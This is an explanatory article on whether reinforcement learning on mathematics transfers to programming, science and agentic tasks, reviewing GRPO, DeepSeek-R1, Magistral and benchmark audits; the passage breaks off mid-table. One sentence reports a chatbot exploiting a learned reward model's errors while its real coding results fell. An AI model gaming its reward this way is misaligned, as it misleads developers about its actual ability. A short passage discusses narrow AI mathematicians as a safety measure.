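# Does Reinforcement Learning on Mathematics Transfer to General and Agentic Abilities?

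## How language models are trained on mathematics, and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2024, the main way to improve such a model at mathematics has been to give it many problems, check its final answers with a program, and adjust the model so that attempts like the correct ones become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short), and it has greatly raised scores on competition mathematics. Whether it also improves programming, planning, tool use or ordinary conversation is a question of transfer, which means a change in performance, positive or negative, on kinds of tasks that were not used in training.

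### From a pretrained model to a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict general text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-documented models of this kind. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the text came from plain web pages and e-books and contained a good deal of mathematics and code, so the model had trained on many examples of worked reasoning before any RL began. The company's researchers think this matters because such a model can already produce plausible solutions, and RL can then find and strengthen the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have indirectly picked up some of their knowledge.

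The base model is the model before the training under study. It is often the raw pretrained network, though some experiments start from a model that has already had instruction training. Both kinds are general models that can already write some code and answer some science questions. "Mathematics-only training" means further training of such a model on mathematics problems alone, and claims of transfer are about what this training added to the model's existing abilities.

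A developer can train the base model further in two ways, separately or one after the other. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses problems with written solutions. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of the given solution, so the model learns by imitation. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, this is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 800,000 examples. Its researchers say a weakness of imitating people is that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from practising.

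RL needs only the answer to each problem, not a written solution. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, whereas in SFT the text comes from elsewhere and may be unlike anything the model would have written. Many projects combine the two. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 776,000 mathematical examples and then ran RL on about 144,000 questions. A year later, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without SFT, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

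### Why mathematics became the training ground

In RL, the reward must be reliable enough that raising it also raises performance on the real task, though it need not be perfect, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Essays and conversation are hard to mark by rule, so RL from human feedback, the older method for training chatbots, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot can then exploit that second model's mistakes. When DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", replaced the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer.

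Mathematics suits such a checker unusually well because its problems are well posed and the answer is often a single number or expression. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives these as the reasons mathematics became a stand-in for reasoning in general. Exams and competitions also supply many problems of known difficulty. The MATH dataset, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. DeepSeek's mathematics set for R1 had 26,000 questions, ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads.

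Filtering shrinks the supply of training problems. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's first reasoning model, engineers began with 699,000 problems. Removing those that a program could not reliably grade left 501,000. The engineers then had models attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those that the models nearly always solved or never solved. They also removed problems where most attempts agreed with one another but not with the official answer, reasoning that the official answer was probably wrong. That left 38,000 problems.

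Grading by program has faults. A model can solve a problem but write the answer in a form the program fails to match, so developers have the model put its answer in a box and use algebra software to decide whether two expressions are equal. Mistral's scheme gives a reward of 0.1 for the right format and a further 0.9 for the right answer. Because the program checks only the answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek and Mistral both discarded proof problems because they had no reliable way to grade them. Specialised theorem provers avoid this difficulty by writing proofs in a language that a computer can check. "Mathematics" in most of this literature therefore means exam and contest questions with short answers, which are a small part of what mathematicians do.

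### The GRPO rule

The common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. ("Policy" is the RL term for the model being trained.) The earlier standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate, partway through an attempt, how well it will turn out. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with others at the same problem.

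Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and two come out right. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The advantage of an attempt is its own reward minus that mean: +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update then pushes the probability of the two correct attempts up and that of the six wrong ones down, with a force proportional to those numbers. In symbols, for attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ at a question $q$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

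$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

and the training changes the model so as to increase, on average over questions,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when generating it. The clip removes any benefit from moving that ratio more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in one update. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized.

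The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that is 0.43, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Mistral's version subtracts the mean, as above, and rescales across a whole batch of groups. In either version the strength of the push depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
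|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

When only a few of the model's sampled answers to a problem are correct, GRPO strongly reinforces them. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. Mistral's engineers therefore removed such groups from their batches, and had selected problems of medium difficulty for the same reason. GRPO can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, but training on easier problems may later enable it to solve ones it can't solve now.

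The penalty for drift is a weak safeguard for the model's other abilities. DeepSeek set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and to only 0.001 for R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer tied the model to its base. Mistral dropped the penalty after finding that the model drifted a long way even with it. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its earlier abilities, so researchers have to test for them.

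### o1 and R1

The method came to wide attention on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a model named o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI described a large-scale RL algorithm that trains the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement did not include the algorithm or the training problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a detailed recipe. Its researchers had first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, but its working was hard to read and mixed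 English with Chinese, so they then built R1 by alternating SFT and RL. Other developers quickly adopted the recipe, and by March 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called RL with verifiable rewards the dominant approach to the later training of reasoning models.

### Four outcomes that go by the name of transfer

R1 made the method standard, but it is a poor test of transfer from mathematics because its RL data included 17,000 programming-contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems as well as 26,000 mathematics questions. When such a model gets better at programming, the gain may come from the programming questions. More broadly, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that work on RL for reasoning mostly trains and tests models within subjects where a program can check the answer.

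Even where the training data are purely mathematical, writers use "transfer" and "generalisation" for several different results. The most modest is that the model keeps its old abilities. For example, a model that scores 70% on a test of instruction-following both before and after mathematics-only training has kept that ability but not improved it. The abstract of *Magistral*, which trains on both mathematics and code, similarly claims that RL on text maintains most of the starting model's capabilities.

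A gain on similar tasks is a stronger result. The usual example is contest programming. Like contest mathematics, it has short, self-contained problems with definite right answers, and the solutions take many dependent steps. Habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach could plausibly carry over.

Law, medicine and conversation are further from mathematics. They depend on knowledge that mathematics problems do not supply, or on judgement and tone that a short answer cannot capture, so a gain there would be more surprising and stronger evidence of general ability.

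In agentic tasks, a model works over many steps, acting on an environment such as a shell, a website or a simulated house and responding to the results. It has to keep track of what it has done, recover from its own mistakes and issue commands in the right form. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, covers models that act in changing environments and excludes RL that only raises scores on static benchmarks. By that standard, a better score on contest programming is not yet evidence of a better agent, even if the agent mostly writes code.

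Researchers also differ on where the training domain ends. DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeekMath by RL on questions from two English collections, MATH and the grade-school set GSM8K. They treated everything else as out-of-domain, including Chinese school mathematics and even the same English problems when the model could use a Python program to solve them. The model improved on all of these tasks. Here those gains count as in-domain because the tasks are still mathematics.

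Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index. They sort twelve benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks, express the gain on each benchmark as a fraction of the base model's score, and average these gains within each group. They then divide the group's average by the average for mathematics, and count a result above zero as positive transfer. Raw scores are a safer guide than this index, because relative gains depend on the base model's score. A model that goes from 10% to 20% on a planning test has gained 100%, while one that goes from 60% to 70% has gained 17%, though both improved by ten percentage points. A small gain in mathematics also makes the index large, because that gain is the divisor.

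These distinctions matter for AI safety because some proposals rely on a strong AI mathematician that can do nothing else. People would ask it hard technical questions, check its proofs by computer and use the results, without having to trust a system that could also write malicious software or act on its own in the world. These proposals need mathematical training not to transfer. If it also improves programming and agentic work, a developer trying to build a mathematician ends up with a more capable general agent. Even without transfer, a model that has kept all its base model's abilities is still a general model. A narrow model would have to remain weak outside mathematics even after someone had tried to bring out its other abilities, for instance by further training.

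### The tests that recur

Most of the experiments use some of the same benchmarks:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 questions and a three-hour limit, and the MAA, the association that runs it, requires every answer to be a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.
- LiveCodeBench tests programming. The team behind *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new problems, so that developers can test a model on ones that appeared after its training.
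- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores as 65% for experts in the field and 34% for skilled outsiders with web access. Most researchers use its hardest 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, where guessing yields 25%.
- ACPBench, from *ACPBench* (2024), poses questions about actions, the changes they cause, and planning.
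- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote about 500 prompts covering 25 types of instruction.
- ALFWorld, from *ALFWorld* (2020), is a simulated house in text. In the version that *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes, the model reads what is in the room and chooses among ten kinds of action to carry out an order such as putting a pillow in an armchair.
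- WebShop, from *WebShop* (2022), is a simulated shopping site where the model must find and buy a product that fits a written request.

ACPBench only tests whether a model can answer questions about plans, though Huan and colleagues describe it as agent planning. Of the eight benchmarks, only ALFWorld and WebShop are agentic tasks, because they require the model to carry out a plan.

Scores on the same test are not always comparable. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@N is the share that it solves at least once in N attempts, which is always at least as high. Some developers instead score the model's most common answer to each problem. Doing this with 64 answers per problem raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%. AIME is so short that one question is worth almost seven points, so DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each. Contamination is harder to correct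 for. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its pretraining data in mathematics alone because they overlapped with test material, but it acknowledges that its filter misses paraphrases because it looks for matching strings of words. It warns that benchmarks from before 2024, which include MATH-500, may still be contaminated.

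## Released reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

The quickest way to look for transfer is to give a released reasoning model and the model it was built from the same tests. Anyone with both sets of weights can do this without training anything, so such comparisons cover far more models than training experiments do. However, researchers can't control how each developer trained its model.

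### The developers' own figures

*Magistral* reports an unusually clean comparison, in which Mistral applied RL to Mistral Medium 3, an instruction-trained model, with no SFT on reasoning beforehand. The resulting model, Magistral Medium, scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, up from 26.8%, and 59.4% on the fifth release of LiveCodeBench, up from 29.1%. Like Mistral's paper, the table below compares these scores with DeepSeek's, with the R1-Zero scores taken from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Aider Polyglot tests programming in several languages.

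| Test (% correct) | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 90.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 12.2 |

Mistral's training set held 35,000 programming problems as well as 38,000 mathematics problems, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the programming gain came from mathematics. The 11-point gain on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, is clearer evidence of transfer from mathematics and code together, because the training set contained no general science questions. Although Mistral trained on text alone, scores also rose on tests with images, by 5 points to 70% on MMMU and by 12 points to 52.1% on the harder MMMU-Pro-Vision. The largest gains came on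 scientific questions that call for reasoning in text. Scores barely changed on instruction-following (86.8% to 87.4% on Mistral's own version of IFEval) and on the company's test of function calling, so the model kept the abilities it already had in those areas.

The two DeepSeek columns describe models built from the same pretrained network, V3-Base. DeepSeek trained V3 with general SFT and RL, and R1-Zero with RL on reasoning problems. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, so comparing R1-Zero with V3, which scored 39.2%, understates the improvement. On Aider Polyglot, comparing R1-Zero's 12.2% with V3's 49.6% overstates the decline. V3-Base never had the instruction training that V3 received, so R1-Zero may have had little ability to lose. The same applies to R1-Zero's 46.6% on IFEval.

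DeepSeek's pipeline for the final R1 contains a better comparison. An intermediate model, Dev1, had been through a short round of SFT, and the first long RL stage turned it into Dev2. During that stage AIME 2024 rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, LiveCodeBench from 57.5% to 63.5% and GPQA Diamond from 66.1% to 70.7%. IFEval barely changed, from 71.7% to 72.0%. On two tests in which another model judges replies to everyday requests, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that this kind of RL greatly improves reasoning but has little effect on user preference. The training problems also covered programming, science and logic, however, so only the scores on everyday tasks are clearly out-of-domain.

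### The Transferability Index

In an independent study, Huan and colleagues later tested more than 20 open models under one protocol, using twelve benchmarks in three groups. The mathematics group has MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group has LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, ACPBench and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group has IFEval, CoQA (questions in a running dialogue about a passage), HaluEval (spotting invented facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

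Written out, their Transferability Index takes the average relative gain in each group $g$ of benchmarks $B_g$:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

where $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$, and expresses it as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

$$TI_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad TI_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

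In one example, researchers trained their own model by RL on 47,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Group | Base (%) | After RL (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
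| OlympiadBench | mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| GPQA Diamond | other reasoning | 42.6 | 57.7 | 0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench | other reasoning | 29.7 | 40.6 | 0.37 |
| ACPBench | other reasoning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 5.11 |
| HeadQA | other reasoning | 37.6 | 40.2 | 0.07 |

The four mathematics gains average 1.76 and the other four average 1.48, so the index is 1.48/1.76, or about 84%. It is this high mainly because of ACPBench. Without ACPBench, the other three non-mathematics gains average 0.26 and the index drops to about 15%.

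The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench is suspiciously low, because Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, and guessing among four options would yield about 25%. The model is probably failing to give its answer in the form the grader expects. Much of the jump to 65.4% may therefore come from learning the answer format rather than from better planning. The 29% index for non-reasoning tasks similarly depends heavily on CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index is about 5%.

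The 2025 version of the paper gives 79.6 for the first index instead of 84. It also gives the trained model's average on the four other-reasoning tests as 60.0, though the four scores average 51.0. The 60.0 looks like a misprint, since the same table puts the RL model only 5.1 points ahead of an SFT model that averages 45.3. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that the model improved outside mathematics, as it gained 15 points on GPQA and 11 on LiveCodeBench.

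The index is even more misleading for some released models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a very small model trained by RL, rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA and from 1.1% to 2.1% on HaluEval, and fell slightly on the other two non-reasoning tests. Yet its index for non-reasoning tasks is 104.5, as if all its gains in mathematics had carried over. Its base model scored zero on both AIME exams, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and the printed index comes out only if one averages the other two mathematics tests. DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval, but its index of −6.8 suggests only a slight loss on non-reasoning tasks because the formula divides by its large relative gain in mathematics.

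### What the raw scores show

These are the scores behind the index for four of the larger RL models that Huan and colleagues tested, with the base model's score first.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-7B | 59.1 → 69.8 | 7.8 → 14.7 | 37.5 → 29.3 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | 64.2 → 75.0 | 15.3 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 39.1 | 57.2 → 63.1 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | 60.4 → 83.0 | 29.7 → 32.9 | 42.6 → 56.1 | 69.2 → 72.0 |
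| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 42.8 → 88.4 | 28.6 → 52.6 | 33.8 → 52.5 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

Programming improved in all four models. Science improved in two and got worse in two, and instruction-following held steady or improved in all but DAPO-Qwen-32B. The researchers' table of indices lists each model's base, size and training method, but not the subjects it trained on. General-Reasoner has the highest index of any released model, 262.9 for other reasoning, but its developers trained it on chemistry and business as well as mathematics. Its index therefore partly measures direct training, although it is meant to measure transfer from mathematics.

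Their main finding is that all nine SFT models in the table have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. The SFT models' losses are also large in raw scores. OpenThinker3-7B, for instance, fell from 80.0% to 41.4% on IFEval. However, seven of the nine SFT models started as instruction-trained chat models, which had a good deal of instruction-following ability to lose, whereas all six RL models started as pretrained models without that training. Some of the SFT losses also look like failures to answer in the expected format. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a statement is factual and guessing would be right about half the time, OpenThinker3-7B scored 64.6% before training and 0.9% after.

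One pair of models in the table does share a base, Qwen3-14B-Base. The RL version of General-Reasoner has a non-reasoning index of 38.9 and the SFT version −56.6, which supports the researchers' reading. By the time the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues had refined the claim to credit on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it wrote itself, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

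### Eighteen models with known training data

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose models better suited to studying transfer, because they required developers to have disclosed their RL data. They began with 466 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that had reasoning mentioned in their descriptions and at least ten likes. They confirmed that 31 had been trained with RL, and kept twelve that had public training data, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a base model able to follow basic instructions. They then added one more model and larger or smaller versions of the ones they had chosen, for a total of 18.

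They tested each model and its base on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. For each domain, they pooled the answers from all the benchmarks and subtracted the base model's accuracy from the trained model's. The result is in percentage points, so a base model's near-zero score can't inflate it as it does the Transferability Index, but the largest benchmarks dominate it.

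On average, RL raised scores by 2.87 points on the kinds of tasks in a model's training data and lowered them by 3.19 points on other kinds. The changes varied widely, from −26 to +30 points in-domain and from −28 to +24 out-of-domain. Only ten of the 18 models improved in their own domain, and six improved outside it.

Formatting failures explain some of the extreme results. Three of the models are Absolute Zero Reasoners, which practise on problems they generate themselves and were built from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. In this evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of easy Python exercises, and the reasoner built on it solved 76.8%. A programming model is unlikely to be unable to solve almost any easy exercises, so at least part of the 76-point gain comes from presenting answers in the expected format. Without the three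 Absolute Zero models, the average in-domain gain shrinks from 2.87 points to about 0.2, and the average out-of-domain loss grows to about 4.1.

Format can also make a trained model look worse than it is. The RL model Skywork-o1-Open fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, and from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the model decides whether a table supports a statement. Both final scores are far below what random guessing would achieve, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drops.

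### The five models trained on mathematics alone

Five of the 18 models had RL on mathematics only, and they provide the most direct evidence in either audit. Hu and colleagues report that such models gained, on average, 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on programming, and infer that the two subjects share a pattern of structured reasoning. HumanEval and MBPP are both sets of easy programming problems. Individual results vary much more than the averages suggest.

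| Model | Mathematics (change in points) | All other tasks (change in points) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +5.40 | +1.67 | 65.2 → 71.3 | 47.4 → 51.1 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | +4.31 | −1.33 | 65.2 → 62.2 | 47.4 → 51.8 |
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | −0.59 | −0.34 | 65.2 → 62.2 | 47.4 → 46.8 |
| OREAL-7B | −0.41 | +8.44 | 35.4 → 49.4 | 20.4 → 80.9 |
| OREAL-32B | +0.61 | −0.04 | 65.2 → 10.4 | 71.8 → 72.4 |

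The reported mean gain of 2.18 in mathematics covers only the first four models in the table. Including the fifth, OREAL-32B, lowers it to 1.86. If the 4.77 reported for programming also leaves out OREAL-32B, it omits the worst result of the five, since that model lost 55 points on HumanEval and fell from 15.4% to zero on BigCodeBench, another programming test.

OREAL-7B raises the programming average. Its MBPP score quadrupled while its mathematics score did not rise, which would be odd if the programming gain were transfer from mathematics. Its base model scored 8.6% on TabFact, so that model too was probably failing to answer in the right format.

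Three of the five models made no statistically significant gain in mathematics. If RL did not make a model better at mathematics, its scores elsewhere can't show whether mathematical improvement carries over. Of the two that improved, DeepScaleR also gained 1 to 6 points on all seven programming benchmarks, while STILL-3 had mixed results.

DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and Open-RS3 were all trained on mathematics from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the differences among them come from the choice of problems and the details of the RL. That base model was distilled from R1, so it had already learned to reason at length before this RL began. These models therefore show what a little more RL adds to a small reasoning model, which may be much less than RL adds to a model that has never had any.

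The audit found no gain outside mathematics and programming. The models that Hu and colleagues group as trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tasks. This fits the idea that practising structured problems does not teach models facts about law or medicine. However, the format failures also affect the knowledge-intensive average, and most of the models in the group had trained on some programming.

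### Why the audits cannot isolate mathematics

A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that happened to a model between two releases. Hu and colleagues list Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as a model trained with RL on instruction-following. It scored 56.2% on AIME 2024, up from 2.9% for its base model, and 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, up from 11.0%. Other stages of Nvidia's training are a more likely explanation for so large a gain in competition mathematics than practice at following instructions. The same doubt applies to the most surprising average in their audit, a 21-point gain in mathematics among the models classed as trained on knowledge-intensive tasks.

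Test conditions also matter. Both teams evaluated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and got similar results on AIME 2024, at 57.3% and 58.1%, but on LiveCodeBench Huan and colleagues measured 55.3% and Hu and colleagues 32.8%. Different problem selections, prompts or limits on answer length could explain this gap, which is several times as large as the average changes in the second audit. The gap does not invalidate the changes that each team reports, because each tested a model and its base in the same way. However, Hu and colleagues capped answers at about 16,000 tokens, which could bias the changes they report, because a model that RL has taught to think for longer will hit the cap more often than its base.

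The models in these audits are also small, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, and neither audit includes an agentic task. The programming gains are the most consistent sign of transfer, but they are confounded by mixed training data, unsuitable base models and graders that some models could not satisfy. To remove these confounds, both teams then trained their own models. Huan and colleagues compared training methods on the same mathematics problems, and Hu and colleagues compared subjects using the same training method.

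## Experiments that train on mathematics and test on programming

A more direct way to look for transfer is to train one model with RL on mathematics problems alone and test its programming before and after. Any difference must come from that training. To judge the size of the gain, researchers can also train a second copy of the model on programming problems alone and see how much the same method improves programming directly. Most of these experiments use versions 5 and 6 of LiveCodeBench, which cover different periods of contest problems, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

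### Mistral's paired runs

Mistral ran both halves of this design on a model with 24 billion parameters, and *Magistral* gives the scores.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| RL on mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| RL on programming only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

RL on mathematics added 15.6 points in programming, which is 78% of the 20.0 points that RL on programming added. RL on programming added 17.5 points on AIME, which is 58% of the 30.3 points that RL on mathematics added.

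Mistral did not publish the number of training steps for either run. Its mathematics and programming sets were almost the same size, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the runs. The answer format could have reduced transfer, because Mistral rewarded a boxed answer in mathematics and a block of code in programming. The mathematics-only model never earned a reward for presenting code properly, but its LiveCodeBench score still rose.

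### Mathematics first, then code

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) started from models that could already reason at length, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They separated mathematics and programming because checking 1,024 mathematics answers took about 4 seconds, while running the tests on 1,024 programs took about 550.

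The mathematics training set held about 49,000 problems. It included only problems that R1 could solve, and excluded those R1 solved in fewer than 2,000 tokens as too easy to need much reasoning. Training used GRPO without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the limit on answer length rose in stages from 8,000 tokens to 24,000. Under the 8,000-token limit, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse because it had to compress its reasoning, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the limit rose to 16,000, its AIME 2024 score climbed from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. The model was then trained on 8,520 programming contest problems.

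| Model and stage | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, distilled start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, after mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after mathematics, then code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B, distilled start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 14B, after mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, after mathematics, then code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

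RL on mathematics alone raised scores by 5.5 to 6.8 points on version 5 of LiveCodeBench and by 3.0 to 3.5 points on version 6. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it accounted for more than two-thirds of the total programming gain on version 5 and less than half on version 6. Chen and colleagues also found that RL on programming reached a higher final score when it started from the mathematics-trained model than from the distilled one.

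The paper's headline gains from mathematics-only RL are higher, at 14.6 and 17.2 points on AIME 2025, but the AIME scores behind them are identical to those of the finished models, which had also trained on programming. The stage-by-stage scores in the table are safer to use, and using them barely changes the programming result.

### Three subjects side by side

Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, compared more subjects on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They started with a model trained with SFT on 3.1 million examples, mostly mathematics, code and science. They applied RL to separate copies of it, using problems that did not overlap with the SFT data.

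| RL data | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics only | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Programming only | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| Science only | 77.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics, then programming | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics and programming mixed | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 |

Mathematics-only RL added 4.0 points in programming, about two-thirds of the 6.2 that programming-only RL added. Programming-only RL barely changed the AIME score. These gains are much smaller than Mistral's, probably because this model had already learned a great deal from SFT in both subjects. The differences on GPQA Diamond are too small to interpret, since 0.9 points is fewer than two of its 198 questions. The team trained each copy until its scores stopped rising and reported the best result, which will have inflated every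 score a little.

After RL on mathematics, the team re-graded the difficulty of the programming problems meant for training and found that the model could now solve many that the starting model could not.

The team wanted a good general reasoner, so it used RL on mathematics alone for the released model. Adding a programming stage slightly improved the main scores but lowered the average over a wider set of tests.

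### Runs in which coding got worse

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, reached a different result with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used GRPO to train its pretrained and instruction-trained versions for 12 passes over each dataset. One dataset was 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection Chen and colleagues also drew on. Another was 10,000 rounds of Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A third run used both datasets. They tested the models' programming on HumanEval and MBPP.

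| Starting model | Mathematics data | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| Pretrained | DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 |
| Pretrained | Countdown | 67.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| Pretrained | both | 72.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| Instruction-trained | none | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| Instruction-trained | DeepScaleR | 72.6 | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| Instruction-trained | Countdown | 72.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 |
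| Instruction-trained | both | 74.6 | 80.5 | 54.4 |

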